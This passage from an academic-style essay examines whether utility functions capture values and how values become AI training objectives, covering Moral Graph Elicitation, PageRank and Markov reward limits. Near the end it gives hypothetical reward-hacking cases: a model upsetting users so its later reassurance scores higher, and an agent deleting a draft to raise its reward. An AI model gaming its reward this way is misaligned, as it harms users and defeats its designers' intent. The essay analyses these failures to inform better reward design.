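The model can also explain when she gives up. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she can write Balanced at all, and that if she can, each hour of trying has an even chance of producing it. The first hour then has a 1 in 4 chance of success. Each failure makes her less confident that she can do it, so the chance falls to 1 in 6 for the second hour and 1 in 10 for the third. The expected benefits of these hours are 0.1, about 0.067 and 0.04. If each hour of trying lowers her utility by 0.05, she should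 try for up to two hours and send Blunt if both fail.

One can compare attentional policies in the same way. Write M(a) for the letters she would have to choose from if she followed policy a, and c(a) for the cost of following it. The value of the policy is

V(a) = E[highest u(x) among the letters x in M(a)] − c(a),

where E stands for the expected value.

The formula describes instrumental policies well. Joan wants to keep a useful friend, and she looks for honest things to say because this tends to produce letters that keep him. If looking for compliments worked better, she would switch. The formula describes the writer less well, because she would attend to honesty even if another search produced the same letter. Adding a utility for attending to honesty would represent only that she wants to attend to it.

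The model has another difficulty, which also affects Joan. To work out whether to search, a person needs utilities for the things she might find, and so needs descriptions of them. But a complete description of a letter would include its full text, so if the writer could fully describe every possible result of her search, she would not need to search.

She can partly avoid this by using a vaguer description, such as "a letter better than Blunt", and estimating from experience how often an extra hour produces one. This works for familiar kinds of search, but badly when she might find something quite different. For example, while trying to soften a sentence, she might realise that she could ask her friend to read a chapter aloud to her instead of sending a letter. She couldn't have estimated from her past letters how likely that idea was, or how good. Smaldino and Richerson (2012) point out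 in *The Origins of Options* that models of sequential search examine when to stop exploring and take the best option so far, but don't explain how new options arise.

### What comes to mind

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that people use one kind of value to think of options and another to choose among them. A *cached* value is a stored average of how good something has been in the past, such as "steak is good". A *context-specific* value reflects the present situation, such as tonight's guest being vegetarian. Cached values are quick to consult, so they determine much of what comes to mind. People then work out context-specific values for those few options.

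A simulation shows why this could be efficient. An agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out an action's value in the current context took 1 unit, and performing an action took 25. An agent that evaluated every action had time to perform only the best one, once, while an agent that relied on cached values could act 41 times but often chose badly. Unless cached values perfectly matched values in the current context, agents did best by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions with high cached values.

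Morris and colleagues then ran nine experiments and analysed the answers of 3,972 people in the United States. In the first, 185 people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that were moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook. Afterwards they listed every food that had come to mind and rated how much they liked each one in general and how good it would be that night.

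| Foods | Measure | Above the midpoint | Below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came to mind | General liking | 66% | 13% |
| Came to mind | Suitability that night | 49% | 33% |
| Chosen | Suitability that night | 85% | 3% |

People tended to think of foods they generally liked, but they chose among those foods by how suitable they were. Once a food had come to mind, people weren't significantly more likely to choose it if they generally liked it. In a later experiment, general liking predicted which foods came to mind better than how often people ate them did.

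Three further experiments separated the two kinds of value more cleanly. Participants first learned through repeated choices that the names of the months were worth different numbers of points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, a task in which the points no longer mattered. Months with more points were still somewhat more likely to come to mind, but the points had no detectable effect on which month a person chose from those they had thought of.

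In another experiment, 387 people imagined that somebody had offered to cook for them, and named the meal they would want either most or least. Liked foods came to mind during the search for the worst meal over six times as often as disliked foods did during the search for the best. This may be partly because people know more foods they like. A version with months avoided that problem, but Morris and colleagues call its results preliminary. The general finding also relies on people's memory of what they considered, and when the points assigned to months were losses instead of gains, they had no significant effect on which months came to mind.

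If the same is true of letters, a writer whose kind letters have usually been well received will think of kind phrases first, even when writing to a friend who has asked for honesty. Someone who inferred her utilities from her final choice wouldn't learn why all her drafts were gentle. She could still have a utility function, since the simulated agents all pursued a single kind of reward and used cached values only to save time.

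The experiments measured liking and points, so they also don't show how values in Edelman's sense affect what comes to mind. An attentional policy might even counteract cached values. Participants seemed partly able to search for foods with suitable features, such as being easy to chew. Similarly, a writer who habitually asks herself what her friend needs to know may think of things to say that have never been well received.

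### When awareness grows

Economists have studied what should happen to a person's beliefs and utilities when she thinks of something new. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start from the acts and consequences she is aware of. A state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have. If the writer is considering two letters, Blunt and Gentle, and thinks each would leave her friend either grateful or hurt, there are 2² = 4 states. If she then thinks of a third letter, Balanced, each state splits in two, depending on how he would take it, which makes 2³ = 8. If she instead realises that a letter might make him give up writing, each of the two original letters has three possible consequences, which makes 3² = 9 states.

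Karni and Vierø assume that she maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. They add an axiom called *invariant risk preferences*, which requires her to rank lotteries over the old consequences as she did before. With a further consistency axiom, they prove that her new utility function extends the old one and that the old states keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the four original states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and she now gives a total probability of 0.2 to the states in which a letter makes him give up. The original probabilities then fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The theory doesn't determine the total of 0.2, or how bad his giving up would be.

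The theory lets a utility function grow without losing what it already contained. But at every stage the person believes she is aware of everything, so she has no reason to look further. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, remove this limitation for consequences by adding a consequence that means "none of the above" and giving it a probability and a utility. The utility is high for someone excited by the unknown and low for someone who fears it. For example, a navigator may prefer the familiar route from Spain to India around the Cape to an untried route west because the familiar one is less likely to lead to something unforeseen.

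The writer could use this theory to decide whether to risk a letter whose effects she can't foresee, but not to decide whether to look for a new letter. Sending a new letter would be a new act, and Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new acts to future work.

Invariant risk preferences can also fail when a discovery changes someone's values. Edelman at first chose colleagues for their brilliance, their efficacy and a shared sense of play. Then he noticed that one colleague shared his excitement about long-term trends, and he began to look for this in others. Noticing it may have changed how he would rank people he already knew about. A defender of the axiom could reply that he had only ranked incomplete descriptions of those people, but then the axiom would rarely apply, because almost any outcome may turn out to have a feature one hadn't considered.

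### Putting a value into words

Taylor thinks people can change their values by finding new words for them. Suppose the writer has always thought of her gentle letters as tactful, but then it strikes her that she has been avoiding her friends' disappointment for her own sake. Once she thinks of this as evasion, her wish to be gentle is no longer quite the same, and Gentle falls in her ranking. In the essay that Watson reprinted, Taylor contrasts such cases with calling a table brown, which doesn't change the table.

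He thinks some descriptions are better than others. In his view, people have a largely inarticulate sense of what matters, and their words can be more or less faithful to it even though they also help to shape it. "Evasion" could be a truthful account of the writer's letters or an unfair one that she adopted in a fit of guilt.

Taylor also does not think that people simply choose their values. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance, and argued that the man could settle the matter only by choosing without grounds. Taylor replies that the man faces a dilemma only because both claims bind him whether or not he chooses them. If he had created both claims himself, he could escape the dilemma by cancelling one.

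A person who asks whether smuggling a radio through customs would be honest already has a standard to apply. In the deepest kind of re-evaluation, she questions the standard itself, and she has only the unformed sense of what is important that she is trying to define. Taylor compares this with work on a philosophical problem, where one often starts from a badly formed question and ends by answering a different one.

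A defender of utility functions can accept much of this and still propose a function that is more fundamental than the writer's current values, one that changes whenever those values change, or one that ranks whole lives, including the changes of value within them.

### A deeper function that she gradually learns

Suppose the writer doesn't yet know the true weight she gives honesty. It is either 0.3 or 0.7, and she thinks these equally likely. If she has to choose a letter today, all three have an expected score of 2. If a conversation with a perceptive friend would first reveal the weight, she could send Gentle at 0.3 or Blunt at 0.7, and score 2.4 either way. The conversation is therefore worth up to 0.4 points to her.

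This account explains how a revision can be a gain in understanding, and why people ask for advice about what they value. But it requires the writer to list the possible values in advance. She can learn how much honesty matters relative to kindness, but not that she should have been attending to something she had never thought of. It also assumes that the conversation doesn't change the true weight. If Taylor is right that putting a value into words partly changes it, the conversation may have helped produce the weight of 0.7.

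Someone who updates her beliefs consistently can't expect her estimate of a value to rise on average, because she should then have raised it already. But a student who enrols in a music class may expect to value music more by the end. A defender of a fixed utility function can answer that she already believes music is worth that much and expects only her enjoyment to increase. This may be true of some students, but others have little idea what they will find valuable in music.

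### A new function after each revision

The simplest response is to give the writer a new utility function whenever her values change. This can fit her choices at every stage without a hidden weight, but it doesn't distinguish insight from manipulation. A sequence of functions would describe a flatterer talking her out of honesty just as well as it describes her discovering that she had been evasive. Each function provides only its own standard for evaluating the change.

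A sequence also doesn't determine what she should do now if she expects her values to change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the writer gives honesty a weight of 0.4 now, expects to give it 0.7 in a year, and must choose between Blunt and Gentle.

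| Letter | Score now | Score in a year | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Gentle | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

If both selves count equally, she should send Blunt, even though she prefers Gentle today. The same is true whenever her later self counts for more than a third of the total.

This gives her a definite way to take future values into account, but it needs more than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides. The unit of each function is arbitrary, so one could multiply all of today's scores by ten, which would give Gentle the higher average. The proposal therefore needs a common scale for the two selves and a weight for each. The writer might reasonably give less weight to a self that a flatterer had shaped than to one that had learned from experience, but she would have to decide separately which changes are improvements.

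### A function over whole lives

If the function ranks whole lives, it can record that decision. The writer could rank a life in which she learns to recognize her own evasions above one in which she never does, and rank both above a life in which a flatterer reshapes her. Her current preference for growing wiser would then be part of her utility function.

A person may not understand the lives she has to rank. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines somebody who has the chance to become a vampire. She can't know what it is like until she becomes one, and by then she may care about different things. Paul argues that becoming a parent can be similar. In such cases a person can't assign a utility to the new life by imagining how it would be for her. Paul suggests that she can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover what it is like. This resembles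 Karni and Vierø's utility for an unknown consequence, and it may be enough to decide whether to begin the new life. But it does little to help her choose between two lives that are equally unknown to her.

Her ranking of lives may also change. At thirty she may rank a life of fame above a life of close friendships, and at sixty she may reverse this, even if she imagines both lives in the same detail each time. She then has another sequence of functions, this time ranking lives instead of letters. A biographer could fit a single function to her life after her death, but it would fit equally well whether or not her revisions were improvements.

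### Working towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people rarely change in a single leap. Thomason explains her view in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name. On this view, future parents imagine what parenthood would be like, try to learn about it and spend time with children, and deciding to go ahead is one step in this longer process. Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of the book, that a decision theory that judges choices by a person's preferences at one time can't explain why such a process is rational. She calls a person in this process an aspirant, someone working to acquire a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp. The aspirant acts on a *proleptic* reason, which partly appeals to her now but which she can fully understand only once she has acquired the value.

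Callard adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values the person already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happens to her rather than something she does. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. The aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become and judges her present efforts by that person's values. This needs no backward causation, because her present desires can still cause everything she does. But Callard's account doesn't by itself show that the later values are better, since somebody could work just as hard at becoming ruthless.

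Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that proleptic reasons are necessary. He discusses Brad and Jane, two students in a music class. Both want good grades, but only Jane would refuse to get them in a way that didn't help her appreciate music. She doesn't fully appreciate it yet, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Katsafanas compares her with himself when he took up running. He hated it at first but liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. Later it became easier, and he began to enjoy his control over his fatigue. He had enough reason to run at every stage, although the reasons changed. Jane can also say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects value it. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, similarly objects that Callard replaces the partial grasp of a reason with a reason that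 has two faces.

Katsafanas's reply seems right about why Jane goes to class. It also suggests a better version of the sequence of functions, in which each gives some weight to understanding what the next will value. Jane wanted to appreciate music before she did, whereas the writer never wanted a flatterer to talk her out of honesty. But a change that someone wants may not be an improvement, and Jane could still mistake her teacher's enthusiasm for her own understanding.

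The writer may be in Jane's position if she admires an editor whose comments are always honest but never hurt anyone. She can't yet write such comments, or say what the editor attends to when he reads. A utility function can represent her preference for spending the evening studying his letters over polishing Balanced. It can't yet assign numbers to the letters she would learn to write, because she hasn't thought of them, and some may be good in ways she doesn't yet know how to look for.

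## What happens when attention-based values are turned into a training objective?

Training an AI model usually means adjusting it so that its behaviour scores higher on some measure. Anyone who wants to train a model on people's values must therefore turn those values into numbers. Klingefjord and colleagues designed a process for this, called Moral Graph Elicitation. They want AI systems to follow values rather than preferences, because preferences depend on how well people currently understand their options. They also define an alignment target as a data structure that one can turn into an objective function, a rule that scores the model's behaviour. These positions are compatible, since one can start from values instead of preferences and still end with scores, but each step from the interviews to the scores loses something.

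### From interviews to a graph

The study recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and the weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what they would attend to in answering, and wrote a card with a title, a summary and a short list of criteria. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card.

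A card can lose conditions that matter to the person. One participant began by calling abortion murder, and GPT-4 gave her a card under which ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that it was asking how her values might guide its interactions with her specifically, so she accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The card on her screen did not include that restriction. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report from the organisation that ran the study, describes the goal as one model that works for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures, not a separate model for each person.

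GPT-4 also merged cards that would direct someone's attention to the same things, which left 85 values. In a follow-up, 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

Next, participants compared values by reading stories, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and judging whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second, for a particular context such as advising someone in distress. In the homework case, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline, since both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. They did not rank igniting curiosity above or below fostering a healthy family environment.

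An arrow doesn't record how large the majority was or why the minority disagreed. The stories are a more serious problem, because Klingefjord and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have been approving of a persuasive story rather than the move itself, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. One could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story about the opposite move and checking whether people approve of that too.

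The finished graph had 100 arrows and one small cycle, whose arrows the researchers ignored when they ranked the values. They also left about 4% of conflicts open, which gives the model discretion in those cases. Finding only one cycle is weak evidence that people's values form a consistent order, because the 100 arrows cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values, and GPT-4 chose which pairs to compare.

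### Where the numbers come in

The graph itself contains no numbers, and it ranks values within a context rather than outcomes. It might record that usefulness is a wiser value than honesty for someone commenting on a friend's manuscript, but it couldn't record that Balanced is a better letter than Blunt.

The first numbers come from PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values point to it. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, then A's win over B also raises D's score. Klingefjord and colleagues note that this assumes some transitivity. They also report a possible advantage in the abortion case. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with experience of the subject expressed most often, rose to the top by PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers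 counted direct votes.

PageRank can also rank a value above others that people judged wiser. Suppose people judge usefulness wiser than both honesty and kindness, but judge patience and respect for the friend's own aims wiser than usefulness. In the usual version, each value passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the values its arrows point to (the ones judged wiser), and all the values share the rest equally. Usefulness then scores higher than either patience or respect.

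| Value | Wiser than | Less wise than | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | – | Usefulness | 0.11 |
| Kindness | – | Usefulness | 0.11 |
| Usefulness | Honesty, kindness | Patience, respect | 0.30 |
| Patience | Usefulness | – | 0.24 |
| Respect | Usefulness | – | 0.24 |

Usefulness gets the highest score, although people judged patience and respect to be wiser. This is because usefulness receives score from two other values, while its own score is split between patience and respect. One could choose only among values that no other value beats, but this would leave patience and respect unranked, since the participants' judgements don't support placing either above the other.

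The second set of numbers would come from rating answers. Klingefjord and colleagues propose generating several answers to a question, identifying the context, looking up the leading value for that context, and having people or a language model rate how well each answer follows that value's card. Because answers are outcomes, these ratings would be something like a utility function over outcomes.

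The rating reduces all the criteria on a card to one number, but the card doesn't specify how to weigh them. For example, the card "Honest Exchange" directs attention both to details that paint a full picture and to openings for the other person to speak. A long, detailed answer may do well on the first and badly on the second, so the rater faces a trade-off much like the writer's trade-off between honesty and kindness. The rater also sees only the answer, not what the model attended to while producing it. A model like Joan, who is honest because her friend is useful to her, could score as well as one like the writer.

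The other proposal is to generate an answer for each value that applies, then train the model to prefer the answer whose value ranks as wiser. This produces ordinary preference data, except that an auditor could trace each preference back to people's cards. However, an answer that follows the wiser value clumsily would always beat one that follows a less wise value well.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that contexts should limit over-optimisation, since no single value applies for long. For example, a user may ask for advice and then start to panic, and a different values card then applies. This is reassuring if training treats each reply separately, but maximising the total over a conversation requires a common scale for ratings under different cards, which the graph doesn't provide. Suppose good replies typically score 6 when the user is calm and 9 when the user is distressed, because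 reassurance is easy to recognise. Two good replies to a calm user total 12, while a slightly alarming reply that scores 5, followed by reassurance that scores 9, totals 14. The model would therefore learn to upset users before reassuring them.

### Models trained since

The 2024 study left training to later work. A funding proposal on Manifund promised a dataset, a fine-tuned model and a paper within roughly four to six months, and the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a plan to fine-tune an open model on a large synthetic moral graph. The result seems to be the Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's LLaMa-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Institute trained it on synthetic conversations, first by imitation and then by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The download page, the Institute's *wise-llama*, lists two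 datasets, one of which is called "wise-data-preferences". The last training step therefore used preferences, although the aim was to derive them from explicit values.

The conversations are synthetic, so the model isn't a direct test of the graph the 500 participants built. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still described structured models of value, including attentional policies, as "mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

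### Learning values from choices

Other researchers start from preferences and try to recover the values behind them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) used data from 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes. They assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They ranked the routes separately by each value, then looked for groups of travellers who gave the three values similar weights. They call each group's set of weights a "value system". With three groups, the method reproduced 84.5% of an average traveller's choices.

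| Group | Travellers | Time | Money | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort first | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Time first | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Money first | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The large weight on comfort may be misleading. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of these, they left the comfort ranking to the model. With a single set of weights for everyone, comfort got a weight of 0.99 and the fit was already 80.7%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the model exploited this freedom, in which case "comfort" partly meant whatever best predicted people's choices.

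The weights may also depend on the trip rather than the traveller. About 23% of the time-first group were travelling on business, compared with 9% overall. Each traveller reported only one kind of trip, so the data can't show whether the same person would weigh time differently on holiday.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to sequences of actions. They explicitly assume that everyone understands each value in much the same way, that a sequence's score on a value is the sum of its steps' scores, and that each person combines values using fixed positive weights. They also assume that a rational agent maximising the weighted total could reproduce the person's value-based decisions. In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability,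 and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, which totals −5.4 against −5.6 for the city route. The researchers warn that such weights depend on the units. If measuring time in smaller units doubled the efficiency scores, the same weights would favour the city route, which would total −9.2 against −9.6 for the motorway.

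Attention-based values can break each of these assumptions. Klingefjord and colleagues found that "honesty" covers several cards, including one about the strength of one's evidence and another about speaking from the heart. Adding up steps fails when two true sentences are misleading together. The fixed weights are less restrictive than they look, because the method also learns the scores. If it gave Balanced 2.5 for both honesty and kindness instead of 2, equal weights would put Balanced first. But no choice of scores could represent a writer for whom kindness counts only in reasonably honest letters. She prefers the kinder of two honest letters but doesn't care which of two evasive letters is kinder. A weighted total can't represent this because the same gain in kindness always adds the same amount.

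The latest tests don't show how often this matters. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues recovered about 97% of the preferences of simulated firefighters and 91% of those of simulated drivers. But the simulated agents chose by weighted totals, so the method was bound to suit them. The paper leaves non-linear and context-dependent value systems to future work.

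### What a reward can express

These methods produce a reward, a number that the system receives at each step and is trained to maximize in total. In the simplest case the reward is *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks.

For example, an assistant comments on two chapters of the friend's manuscript. It may be blunt about both or gentle about both, but a mixture would confuse the friend. Its state records only which chapter it is reading. Let b₁ and g₁ be the rewards for being blunt or gentle about the first chapter, and b₂ and g₂ the rewards for the second. The two acceptable policies earn b₁ + b₂ and g₁ + g₂, and the two mixed ones earn b₁ + g₂ and g₁ + b₂. The acceptable policies have the same combined reward as the mixed ones, so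 they can't both earn more than the mixed ones. If the state also recorded how the assistant treated the first chapter, a reward of 1 for treating the second the same way would be enough. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, determine exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. A person's preferences over sequences of events must meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and one more. If t is a first step, and h and h′ are two ways of continuing, then

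u(t then h) − u(t then h′) = γ(t) · [u(h) − u(h′)],

where γ(t) is a discount that can vary with the step. So the first step can change how much the difference between two continuations matters, but can't reverse which is better. For example, if the writer's first email named the manuscript's main fault, she might rather follow it with encouragement than with the same criticism again. If it didn't, she might prefer to send the criticism. Since the first email reverses her preference, no reward that scores each email by itself can represent it.

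Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, show that one Markov reward can replace several only when the combined goal ranks policies as a weighted sum would. This rules out lexical priority and maximizing how well the worst-served value is served. They also discuss goals that depend on what could have happened, such as that of Sen's dinner guest, who cares whether anyone else could still have had an apple. A reward can reproduce such a goal in one known setting, but it must change when the available options change.

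### When the reward has to remember

A context-dependent criterion needs a reward that depends on history when two different pasts lead to the same current state but call for different conduct. It doesn't need one when the current state is enough to identify the context, such as when a user's latest message shows that he is panicking.

An AI agent trained on the writer's rule about small differences in honesty could increase its reward by deleting a draft. An earlier formula gave each letter its kindness score, minus 10 if she passed over a letter at least 2 points more honest. If the agent's reward uses this formula and counts only the drafts that still exist, the agent earns 2 by sending Balanced when all three are available. But if it first deletes Blunt, it earns 3 by sending Gentle. If the formula also counted deleted drafts, Gentle would earn −7 whether or not the agent deleted Blunt.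 If the writer would accept Gentle after losing Blunt by accident, the reward must also depend on how Blunt was lost.

For a chatbot, the state can include the whole conversation, so a reward can depend on anything in it. Accounting for a relevant event is harder when it happened last week, or when an agent acts over thousands of steps. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed *reward machines*, which keep track of a few facts, such as whether somebody has already named the fault. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying goals, including reward machines, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

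If everything is recorded, some reward will fit any behaviour, as with redescribed outcomes, so somebody still has to decide which details count. The interviews could help with this. For example, if a card directs attention to what the friend already knows, the reward has to depend on what he has been told.
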